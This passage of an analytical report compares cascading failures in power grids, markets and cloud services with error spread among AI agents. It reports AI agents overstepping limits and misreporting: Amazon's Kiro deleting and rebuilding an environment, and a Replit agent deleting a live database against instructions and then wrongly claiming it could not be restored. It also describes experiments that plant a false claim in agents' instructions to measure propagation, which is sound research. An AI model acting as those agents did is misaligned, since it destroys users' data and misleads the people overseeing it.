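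Biswas and Goehring tested the effect of the grid's state more directly. They took 1,193 US outages from 2002 to 2016 and separated those that began by day from those that began at night, when demand is much lower. Among outages that began by day, those affecting ten times as many customers were about 14 times rarer, compared with about 60 times rarer among those that began at night. The contrast between summer and the off-peak months was similar, at 17 and 55 times. An outage that starts when the grid is heavily loaded is thus more likely to become a very large one. Higher demand doesn't itself inflate the measured size of an outage, because the number of customers doesn't rise when each uses more electricity.

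Some of the daytime and summer triggers may also have been bigger, though, because thunderstorms are more common in the afternoon and the hurricane season overlaps with the summer peak. To separate the effect of load from that of trigger size, researchers would need to compare similar triggers at different loads.

### Why the tail might be heavy

In *Critical points and transitions in an electric power transmission model*, Carreras, Lynch and colleagues (2002) raised demand step by step in a simulated grid. The distribution of blackout sizes had a power-law tail near the levels of demand at which generators or lines reached their limits. Real grids have shown such tails for decades and in several countries, so if the model explains them, something must keep those grids near their limits.

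Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld proposed a general mechanism in 1987, which they called self-organised criticality. For example, as grains of sand fall onto a pile one at a time, the pile gets steeper until some of the sand slides down and reduces the slope. The pile therefore stays close to the angle at which one more grain may move a few others or start an avalanche across the whole pile, and the sizes of the avalanches follow a power law.

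Demand on a grid grew by about 2% a year and slowly used up the spare capacity. After a blackout, engineers strengthened the lines involved. A weak grid therefore has many blackouts and gets many upgrades, until blackouts become rare and growing demand uses up the new capacity. Carreras and colleagues found in 2004 that the blackout record and a simulated sandpile had strikingly similar statistics, though they did not claim that a sandpile is a model of a grid. Their group's simulation of a growing grid, called OPA, also settles near its limits and produces a similar tail in the distribution of blackout sizes.

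In Carlson and Doyle's theory of highly optimised tolerance (1999), the heavy tail results from good design on a limited budget. Suppose a utility can afford 12 barriers that stop blackouts from spreading, and it serves two regions of equal size, one with 25 times as many faults as the other. If the size of a blackout is inversely proportional to the number of barriers in its region, the utility minimises the average loss by putting ten barriers in the region with frequent faults and two in the other. Blackouts in the less protected region will then be five times as large. A system designed this way handles the faults its designers expected well, but handles those they thought rare or never considered badly.

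According to Dobson and colleagues, Stubna and Fowler applied this theory in 2003 to the North American records. The theory predicts that blackouts ten times as large are ten times rarer if blackouts spread along one dimension. The records are close to this prediction, and the fit improved when they allowed for designers putting some protection in the wrong places.

Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) propose a simpler explanation in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*. When failed lines split a grid into islands, an island that is short of power has to cut off customers, and the shortage depends mostly on the size of the largest city involved. City sizes have a heavy tail, so blackout sizes do too. In US data, the two tails are very similar. In their simulation of the German grid, at least 90% of blackouts involved only one such split, whereas a branching process would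 build up a blackout through many small steps.

In Nesti and colleagues' formula, running lines at 70% of their emergency limits instead of 90% would make very large blackouts only about 30% rarer, provided the grid still split in the same places. They suggest that money might do more good if spent on local generation and storage, which help people get through a blackout.

### What data could separate the explanations

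All of these explanations lead to a power law, so we can't use the shape of the tail to choose between them. Some models of power grids also produce a power law, but others produce only very small or very large blackouts. To find out why, Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid and the Motter and Lai model*, examined how the distribution of blackout sizes changes with the spare capacity of the lines and the rules for how overloaded lines fail.

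Self-organised criticality predicts that spare capacity shrinks before large blackouts and recovers afterwards, and that each blackout influences later ones through the upgrades that follow it. Testing this properly would take decades of data on how close each line ran to its limit. The blackout records alone give weak support. The 2004 analysis found moderate correlations between blackouts far apart in time, but the longer record showed only mild correlations in the east and inconclusive results in the west.

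Highly optimised tolerance predicts that the largest blackouts mostly follow faults the designers had not planned for. To test this, researchers would need to know which faults the designers had planned for. Under self-organised criticality, a routine fault can also start a huge blackout. The finding about weather fits self-organised criticality slightly better, since storms are an expected trigger but led to the same mix of sizes. This is a crude test, though, because "weather" covers both ordinary thunderstorms and once-in-a-century hurricanes.

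If city sizes cause the heavy tail in blackout sizes, a country whose cities are all of similar size should have a lighter tail. More than one of these mechanisms may also operate in the same grid.

### How far line outages spread

Blackout records leave out faults that never cut off any customers. Records of individual line outages include them, so they can be used to estimate the propagation ratio, r. *Obtaining Statistics of Cascading Line Outages Spreading in an Electric Transmission Network* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2015) used 10,942 automatic outages from 14 years at one utility and found an average r of 0.28, close to the earlier estimate of 0.29.

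They grouped outages into cascades by time, so unrelated outages could end up in the same cascade by chance. To test how much this mattered, they gave the same outages random times and repeated the analysis. The average r fell to 0.08, and only four outages fell in the fourth stage of a cascade or later, compared with more than 800 in the real data. The grouping therefore doesn't explain the long cascades, although storms that break several lines may still account for some of them.

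The failures often jumped long distances. Only about one stage in six was followed by the failure of a neighbouring line, and half of the jumps covered more than 100 miles. Models in which failure passes only between neighbours, such as Watts's, leave out most of this spread. Of the 20 lines that most often started cascades, half were not among the 20 that most often continued them, so reinforcing only the lines where cascades start would leave many of the lines that spread them unprotected.

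Much of the spreading seems to happen after the first moments. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) covers only the rapid action of protective equipment. In its fitted curve, events become about 17 times rarer each time the number of lines out doubles. *Using historical utility outage data to compute overall transmission grid resilience* (2019) gives a factor of only about six for whole cascades. If the two sets of records are comparable, the heavy tail comes largely from later, slower stages, when operators may have time to act.

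Estimating r also takes much less data than estimating the tail. According to the 2016 update, one year of outages from a large utility is enough. In *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, Ren and Dobson (2008) combined an estimate of r with the number of initial outages to predict how often cascades of each size would occur.

### How preventing small blackouts can make large ones more common

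In their 2004 paper, Dobson and colleagues used the OPA simulation to see what happens when operators get better at stopping small cascades. Overloaded lines in the simulation normally fail with a certain probability. The researchers prevented these failures whenever only a few lines were overloaded, then let the grid adjust over many simulated years. Small cascades became rarer, but large ones became more common.

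In this simulation, only the lines involved in a blackout get upgraded. Fewer small blackouts therefore mean fewer upgrades, and because demand keeps growing, the grid runs closer to its limits. When operators fail to stop a cascade, the grid has less spare capacity to absorb it. The researchers compare this to forest fires, where putting out every small fire lets brush build up and makes the fire that eventually escapes much larger.

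This result comes from a simulation of a network with 118 nodes, and nobody has shown that it has happened in a real grid. Dobson and colleagues say it is an open question how close real grids are to the balance that the simulation reaches. The effect also depends on upgrades following failures, which would not be the case for a utility that adds capacity on a fixed schedule. The 2016 update notes that some measures reduce both small and large blackouts.

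Something similar could happen with AI agents if companies gave them more freedom whenever incidents were rare and took it back only after a failure. Better filters for small errors would then lead to wider permissions, and an error that got past them could do more damage. To detect this, a company would have to track its agents' permissions as well as its incident count.

### What records of AI incidents lack

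Of the 6,687 cascades in the 14-year record of line outages, 5,589 stopped at the first stage. No comparable record exists for AI. Public lists of AI incidents come largely from press reports and companies' own disclosures, so they include errors that caused visible harm but few that did not. If the utility had recorded only the cascades that spread, every trigger would seem to spread, when only about one in six did.

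Dobson calculated in 2018 that about 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the chance of a cascade of ten or more stages to within a factor of 1.5, if the tail of the distribution keeps the same form. That is just over two years of records at this utility. (The paper gives 1.3 years, but that figure appears to count outages instead of cascades.) A company that runs thousands of agents and logs their errors, along with what each error led to, might collect as many errors far sooner.

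AI incidents also have no common measure of size. Engineers can compare any two blackouts by the megawatts lost or the number of customers affected, and the three measures in the 2004 analysis gave similar tails. The size of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could be measured by the number of agents that took part (roughly 700), the number of systems they broke into, or the cost of repairs. None of these would help compare it with a chatbot that gave a million people the same wrong medical advice. Without a shared measure, nobody can say how much rarer large AI incidents are than small ones.

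A long record is most useful if the system stays much the same. The calculations in the 2016 update assume that the distribution of blackout sizes did not change over 22 years, which is getting harder to defend even for grids. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) attributes the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal mainly to unstable voltage, with cascading line overloads playing a smaller part. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) reports that the two countries' entire grid collapsed after generators supplying 2,000 MW disconnected, and argues that a high share of renewable power can shift cascades towards faster processes. The evidence on overall risk is mixed, since the study of future European grids also cites findings that a high share of wind and solar power does not necessarily make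 a grid more vulnerable.

AI systems change much faster than grids. A company may replace a model within months and give its agents new tools or permissions in between, so ten years of incidents would come from many different systems. Developers are unlikely to observe any one of them long enough to measure how often very large failures occur, but they could estimate r for each new version.

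## Investigations of recent failures in automated systems

Researchers can count failures from outage records but can rarely use them to trace a failure minute by minute. Exchanges, cloud companies and network operators log events to the second, so their investigators can often work out how each step of a failure led to the next. Many of these steps happen too fast for anyone to intervene, which makes these failures a closer comparison for AI than reactor accidents are.

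### The Flash Crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares, traced that day's crash to this sale. The company had automated the selling with a computer program. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

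The market was already under strain. Investors feared that Greece would default on its debt, and the value of offers to buy E-minis had fallen by 55% since the morning. Within the previous year, the same company had sold at least as many contracts in one day without causing a crash. That time it used human traders as well as programs that took account of price, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it completed the whole sale in about 20 minutes. The size of the sale alone therefore can't explain the crash. The speed of the selling and the state of the market both differed, and the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

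High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling the contracts to one another. Regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect (quoted in Mother Jones, 2010). In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

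All this trading made the program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 900 in the next. If fast traders pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though there are no new buyers. The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By then, offers to buy SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, had dropped to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

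At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused trading in E-minis for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry association, explains that this kind of pause is meant to stop a cascade of stop-loss orders. These are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. During the pause, traders can enter new orders but no trades take place. Prices then steadied and rose. In slides presented later that month, the SEC (2010) dated the rebound from the pause.

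The timing alone might be a coincidence, but the program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by then. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes while prices were rising. Its selling no longer drove the price down once buyers had returned.

The pause covered only the futures market. Many automated traders had also stopped trading individual shares. In the minutes around the crash, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell nearly 1,000 points and ended the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

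#### Who caused it

The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports that the company denied causing the crash. Terrence Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME's parent company, told the Senate that CME's markets had functioned properly that day and that traders had exchanged 5.7 million E-mini contracts. The sale of 75,000 was about 1.3% of these. But most traders who sold that day also bought, so a share of total volume understates the effect of someone who only sells. By 2:45 p.m., sellers with a lasting reason to sell had sold about 30,000 more contracts than similar buyers had bought. The program had sold 35,000 by then, enough to account for the whole gap.

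In 2015 US prosecutors charged another trader, Navinder Sarao, who worked from his parents' house in London. They said he had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that other traders would think prices were about to fall. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. The regulators' 2010 report had not mentioned him. His orders may have worsened the imbalance on 6 May, but he had used the same method on many other days when no crash followed.

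The economists Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun studied the exchange's records of individual trades and found that high-frequency traders behaved on 6 May much as they had on the previous three days. They argue that these traders did not cause the crash, but that their normal trading made it worse. A regulator looking for unusual behaviour among these traders before the crash would have found little.

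### Trading halts since 2010

US share markets had circuit breakers in 2010, but these halted trading only if the Dow fell by 10%, and it fell by about 9%. Under the current rules, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day. Exchanges also pause trading in any single share for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average.

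The market-wide halts took effect on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. The index never fell as much as 13% on those days, but it closed between 5% and 12% down on each of them. When the mechanics of trading alone cause a fall, a halt can give buyers time to return, but it can't remove bad news. Nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without a halt.

Other trading halts have worked less well. On the morning of 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times, and traders then struggled to value funds that held paused shares. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then abandoned it. One likely reason for the closures is that investors hurried to sell as prices approached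 the limit, before they lost the chance, much as depositors rush to withdraw money from a bank that might close. The two Chinese limits were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States.

A committee that advised the US regulators judged that the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but could be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. A computer can reassess a price in five seconds, but a person needs longer to find out whether a frightening report is true.

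### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database that many other services of Amazon Web Services (AWS) rely on, became unreachable in northern Virginia. In its summary of the outage, Amazon attributed the failure to a flaw in the software that maintains the database's internet address. Two copies of a program were updating the address at the same time. One was running unusually late and replaced a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. The flaw had existed for some time but did no harm until the two copies happened to run in that order.

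Amazon rents out computing power through its EC2 service. A management system regularly checks each of EC2's physical servers, and it needs DynamoDB to complete the check. EC2 can't place new work on a server that misses its check. As the DynamoDB outage went on, more and more servers missed theirs.

Engineers restored the address at 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours. The management system then tried to reconnect to all those servers at once. There were so many servers that its requests expired before it could finish them, so it kept queuing them again and made no progress. This is a metastable failure of the kind described earlier, and the engineers had no set procedure for it. Shortly after 4 a.m. they began to limit the incoming work and restart some of the machines that ran the management system, and by 5:28 a.m. it had reconnected to all the servers.

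The backlog then caused another failure. New virtual machines came into service before they received their network settings, so automatic health checks failed and took capacity out of service, even though the machines were sound. Engineers turned off the automatic removal. EC2 was working normally again at 1:50 p.m., 14 hours after the outage began and more than 11 hours after the original fault was repaired.

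Snapchat, Signal, several banks and other services went down. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million. Nobody has seriously disputed Amazon's account, though only Amazon has the logs. Amazon promised to limit how much work the management system accepts when its queue is long, which would act as a circuit breaker during recovery.

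### The US ground stop of November 2026

On 21 October 2026 a technician tried to install a new device at El Dorado, Arkansas, for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network. He failed and stopped work, then tried again on 13 November. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the main fibre-optic line had a fault the technician didn't know about, which kept the router from configuring itself properly. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through", and this set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

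The flood began at about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop*. Modern web services routinely handle that rate of 200 to 250 a second, so the limits of the older equipment probably contributed a good deal to the collapse. L3Harris has run the network since 2002 and is replacing its copper lines with fibre. The company had told lawmakers that it had installed 400 upgraded routers but that only 69 were operational.

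As the flood spread through the shared network, controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct high-altitude flights began to report intermittent radar and communications signals. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that both primary and backup lines were affected. Backups give little protection when the same flood can reach them. Bedford was surprised that one device at a remote site could have this effect, according to Inquisitr's *FAA chief Bryan Bedford says botched router install caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The case fits Perrow's concept of interactive complexity.

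Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and that air traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The ground stop acted as a circuit breaker. It kept more planes from taking off while controllers had unreliable information and gave technicians time to find the fault, though it did nothing to the flood. Afterwards the FAA disabled a suspect function on about 60 routers as a precaution.

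The failure disrupted more than 18,000 flights and affected 1.5 million passengers over three days, according to The Straits Times.

#### The dispute over blame

L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper to fibre on one circuit. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on 2 December that the company had misconfigured the router and had not monitored the network adequately (ABC News, *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators*, 2026). He conceded that the FAA had not supervised L3Harris as closely as it should have. His department then asked its Inspector General to investigate the company, which promised to cooperate. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the device's maker, says the device was not a router and worked as configured.

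These accounts can all be partly true, since the flood could have required a faulty line, an unsuitable pair of devices and a technician who continued despite the problem. The accounts differ mainly in who would have to pay. Duffy and Bedford also have an interest in stressing the network's age, since they are asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control.

L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic. That is some evidence that installations are usually harmless, but weaker evidence that these devices are, because so few of the upgraded routers were operational. A router that L3Harris had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also had problems. A technician's mistake in Arkansas can't explain that, unless someone had made a similar mistake in Texas. Engineers could test the competing explanations by connecting the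 same devices to a copy of the network, with and without the faulty line.

### The Microsoft 365 outage

The day before the ground stop, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. Microsoft had introduced the defect in a July software change. It involved lock contention, in which many tasks wait for something that only one can use at a time. Under heavy load, the waiting tasks used up a server's memory and processing power until the server stopped responding.

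At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States led the Teams chat service to switch automatically to the gateway that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service. The system kept working for 15 hours, until North American traffic reached its daily peak and servers began to fail at 16:20 UTC.

It is hard to say which of these events caused the outage. The routing problem came first, so it counts as the trigger. But the defect had been present worldwide for more than three months without effect, and North American traffic peaks every working day. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) quotes Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible, as saying that the missing capacity "had no impact on its own". According to Microsoft's report, all three conditions together would have been within normal limits without the defect. Microsoft's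 load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly older machines with fewer processing cores, on which it was less severe.

A safety feature in Microsoft's systems spread the failure by redirecting traffic from unresponsive gateway servers to the others. With 14% of servers missing, each remaining server carries about 16% more than its usual load. The load doubles when half are missing and is five times as high when 80% are missing. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna describing "a cascading failure from server to server". This resembles the CASCADE model, in which each failure adds load to every remaining part. Partitions between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate fault prevented this. The defect spread across the fleet in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80%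 of servers were unresponsive.

Engineers did not establish until 19:20 UTC that the problem was the number of missing servers and not a surge in traffic, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Servers that came back met a backlog of requests and failed again. The usual method of undoing a bad change was also slow because this change had been in place for months. Engineers eventually took servers out of service in groups, sometimes more than half a region at a time, then installed a repair and restarted them before letting traffic back in, according to Mint's *Microsoft explains global outage* (2026).

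The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that it affected hundreds of hospitals, surgeries and other health services in Britain, some of which cancelled operations. It also reached Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which use Microsoft's services. The consultancy Anderson Economic Group put the losses at about $7 billion. A headline in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026) gives insured losses of $100 million to $700 million. The gap is not surprising, since many businesses have no insurance against a supplier's outage. Microsoft found that no business messages had been permanently lost.

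#### What remains unclear

Microsoft's account changed as it learned more. The day after the outage began, it blamed an earlier network capacity upgrade. Lamanna later said that the missing 14% came from an unrelated issue the day before, but in its final report Microsoft attributed it to planned maintenance. News reports also differ on whether the 80% figure applies to all gateway servers or only to those in North America. These discrepancies don't change the main sequence of events, but no outside body has published an investigation that could confirm it.

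Lamanna also told colleagues that the component had gone through "roughly ten years' worth of acceptable failures", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. This may mean that the gateway usually absorbs its faults. It may also mean that a decade of small failures had led engineers to expect the next one to be small. A record of how many failures occurred and how close each came to spreading would help show which reading is right.

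Microsoft now plans to make its failure zones smaller and divide up gateway capacity, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). Both measures trade more frequent local outages for fewer global ones. During a local shortage, servers elsewhere could no longer take all the extra traffic.

### The CrowdStrike update as a contrast

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. This was a common-cause failure, because each computer crashed after receiving the same bad file and none crashed because another had. It still led to cascades in some organisations. Delta Air Lines, for example, lost track of its crews and cancelled flights for days.

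CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. If it had sent the update to a few thousand computers first, it would have seen them crash and could have stopped there. Microsoft did introduce its July change gradually, over several weeks, and saw nothing wrong. A gradual release catches defects that appear immediately, but it is much less useful against those that appear only when unusual traffic coincides with reduced capacity. Finding those requires tests that deliberately overload the system.

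### Whether the November failures were connected

Several banks and airlines had technical failures in the same month, and AWS also had problems. Officials ruled out a coordinated cyberattack, and *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* (Silverman, 2026) describes the failures as unrelated. Microsoft's outage had ended more than four hours before the ground stop began, and the official accounts describe separate mechanisms.

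Two huge failures on consecutive days can be a coincidence, and such coincidences are not very rare. If failures big enough to lead the national news happen independently, at a rate of one a month, the chance that at least two fall on the same day or on consecutive days at some point in a year is about 42%. If there are only four such failures a year, the chance is about 5%. People also notice clusters after they happen, and two failures in the same week would probably also have made people ask whether they were connected.

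Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, suggested a common influence when he told CBS News that AI had made it much easier to find security flaws in software. Companies therefore have to fix flaws faster than ever, before attackers can use them, and have less time to test each fix. TechRadar's *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly security release fixed about 200 flaws in June and more than 1,200 in November. If each fix carried the same small risk of causing an outage, six times as many fixes would cause six times as many outages, and hurried testing would add to that.

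The two largest failures don't support this explanation. Smith himself said that Microsoft's outage "was not linked to A.I.", according to National Herald's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft*. He blamed the July change, a more recent update and a shift in traffic. At the FAA, installing new hardware for a long-planned move from copper to fibre triggered the failure. The explanation has better support for the banks, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described their problems as glitches associated with security updates. But he said this in a television interview, and a proper test would require the banks to publish what failed and which updates preceded it.

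Smith's warning may still be right about the coming months. A faster pace of change could make unrelated failures more frequent everywhere, so clusters would occur more often by chance. Researchers could check for this by comparing the number of outages that followed security updates before and after the summer of 2026, when the number of fixes rose. Counting all outages would be less useful because it would include cases like the ground stop.

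Patching quickly also conflicts with the lesson of the CrowdStrike update. Jason Henderson, who runs Microsoft's core 365 services, wrote in a memo that one urgent fix had recently taken five to six days to reach every server, according to Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*. For the most urgent security problems, he wants a fix safely deployed worldwide within an hour of detection. A one-hour target leaves little time to see how a fix behaves on the first few servers. A company has to weigh the risk that an attacker exploits a known flaw before it is fixed against the risk that a hasty fix brings down the service, and AI may be increasing both risks.

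### Failures set off by AI agents

The software in the cases so far followed fixed rules, but in December 2025 an AI coding agent called Kiro played a part in a 13-hour disruption at AWS. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the agent make changes to a system, and that it had decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment. Amazon replied that the cause was an engineer's access rights, which were wider than intended, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool. It added that the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service customers use to track their spending, in one region.

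Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's can both be true, because the permissions allowed the deletion and the agent chose it. Whether AI made the accident more likely depends on how often engineers with the same access would have made the same choice, and nobody has published a figure for that.

In an earlier case, in July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. If he had believed it, he might have lost the data permanently. The light on the control panel at Three Mile Island also gave people false information when they had to decide what to do.

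In each case, one agent did the damage in a few steps and other systems did not fail in turn, so neither was much of a cascade. The incidents show that an agent with wide permissions can be a trigger, and that the damage depends on what the agent can reach and whether a backup exists. They do not show how readily one agent's error leads to another's.

Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse the health of its systems during future outages. This help could be valuable, because in November its engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats and struggled to agree on what was happening. An agent that only reads logs can mislead engineers with a wrong diagnosis, and one with permission to restart servers or redirect traffic could also spread a failure directly.

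In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, described earlier, agents acted on one another's messages on a much larger scale. The attack subsided on 13 July, two days after it began. About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part, but that count does not show how many joined because of what others had posted and how many would have joined anyway. Experimenters can test this by controlling which messages each agent sees.

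## Experiments on how errors spread among AI agents

Experiments on how errors spread among AI agents have had opposite results. In one, a single false claim spread to every agent in five of the six systems tested. In another, answers contained fewer unsupported claims after each handoff from one agent to the next. Both results can be right, because the two experiments differ in many ways. A third experiment, which measures how each agent responds to an error, helps explain why the results differ.

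### One false claim in six systems

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six frameworks, which are software packages that make several AI agents work together on a task. Each framework ran three or four agents with separate jobs, such as planning, writing code and reviewing it. Two frameworks used a chain, in which each agent builds on earlier agents' work. Two used a star, in which a manager hands out work and collects the results. The other two used a mesh, in which all the agents read the same conversation.

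The researchers added a plausible but outdated notice to the first agent's standing instructions, saying that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In five frameworks, every agent adopted the claim in every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% did. The groups included a reviewer, but this did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

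In the two star frameworks, adoption depended heavily on where the claim entered. When the manager received it, all the agents adopted it. When a worker received it, the average adoption rate was 10% in one framework and 16% in the other. Xie and colleagues conclude that a manager can keep a worker's error from reaching the other agents. But if the worker that received the claim had always adopted it, the rate would have been at least 25%, or one agent in four. So in many runs even that worker can't have adopted it, unless the count left that worker out. In one of the frameworks the manager calls on workers one at a time, so the worker with the claim may sometimes have had nothing to do.

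They also argue that errors get harder to correct with time. Agents had produced an average of 1.0 round of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 rounds before one at step 6. A late correction therefore has more to clean up, but the researchers counted only the work done before each correction, so these figures don't show that late corrections fail more often.

### The adoption model

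Xie and colleagues model the claim as an infection. In each round, an agent that has adopted the claim has a probability β of passing it to each agent that reads its output. An agent that has adopted the claim drops it with probability δ. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim, then one round later it is

(1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ)],

where the product ∏ covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers an agent that already had the claim and kept it. The second covers an agent that did not have it and picked it up from at least one source.

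Under this rule, correct messages give an agent no protection, unlike in the threshold models described earlier. The researchers compared their data with two versions of the infection model but not with a threshold model, so the experiment doesn't show which rule agents follow.

How fast a claim spreads at first also depends on the shape of the network, which is represented in the model by one number, the spectral radius ρ. This is the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of the matrix that records which agent reads which. In the long run, the number of routes a message can take grows by a factor of ρ with each extra step. In a mesh of four agents, every message has three readers, so the number of routes triples at each step and ρ = 3. In a star with three workers, the manager's messages have three readers but a worker's messages have only one, so the number of routes triples every two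 steps and ρ = √3, or about 1.73.

While few agents have adopted the claim, each round multiplies their expected number by about 1 − δ + βρ. That number therefore grows at first only if βρ is greater than δ.

For a mesh of four agents in the framework AutoGen, the researchers estimated β = 0.26 and δ = 0.10. This makes βρ = 0.26 × 3 = 0.78, far above δ, so the number of adopters grows by 68% a round at first. An agent keeps the claim for an average of 1/0.10 = 10 rounds and passes it to 0.78 others in each, so the propagation ratio is r = 7.8. A group of four has only three other agents, so there are soon none left for the claim to spread to.

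#### One-way chains

The growth condition is misleading for a one-way chain. Every route ends at the last agent, so the number of routes can't keep growing and ρ = 0. βρ is therefore zero for any β, and the condition predicts no growth. Yet when the researchers tested a five-agent chain, 92% of agents had adopted the planted text by the end. They estimated β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005 for this chain, but reported checks of the growth condition only for a star and a mesh.

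The condition shows whether a claim can keep circulating indefinitely. In a one-way chain it can't, because no agent passes it back, but it can still reach every agent once. The full equation accounts for this, and only the shortcut based on ρ fails. For a chain, the chance that a claim survives each hand-off is more useful than ρ. If that chance is 92% and each agent has one opportunity to pass the claim on, the claim reaches the fifth agent 72% of the time and the twenty-first 19%.

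#### How much the fit proves

For these chain figures, the researchers planted a random, meaningless codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if the exact codeword appeared in its output. These values of β therefore measure how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they rely on a false statement.

The model's curves fit the codeword data closely, but this is weak evidence for the model because each curve had two adjustable parameters and only four data points. When the researchers fitted the model to records of agents working on real tasks, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

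The estimates of β also varied with the shape of the network, from 0.92 in the chain to 0.67 in the star and 0.37 in the mesh. β therefore seems to depend on more than the agents, and an estimate from one network is a poor guide to another. Xie and colleagues call their risk measure a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated prediction.

### Chains in which errors shrink

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, which are mistakes that models make on their own. They ran 500 chains of agents on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and the second wrote a new version after seeing the question and the first answer. Half the chains had a third agent, which saw both earlier answers. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

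The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly each claim was supported, from 0 to 1. The score combined a comparison against reference facts with a language model's judgement. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the third. In two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345.

They also followed false claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% unchanged and made 7% worse, while 11% disappeared. Roughly 30% to 50% therefore survived each hand-off, depending on whether weakened claims are counted. At that rate, only about 1% to 6% would survive four hand-offs, compared with 72% in the example based on the codeword chain.

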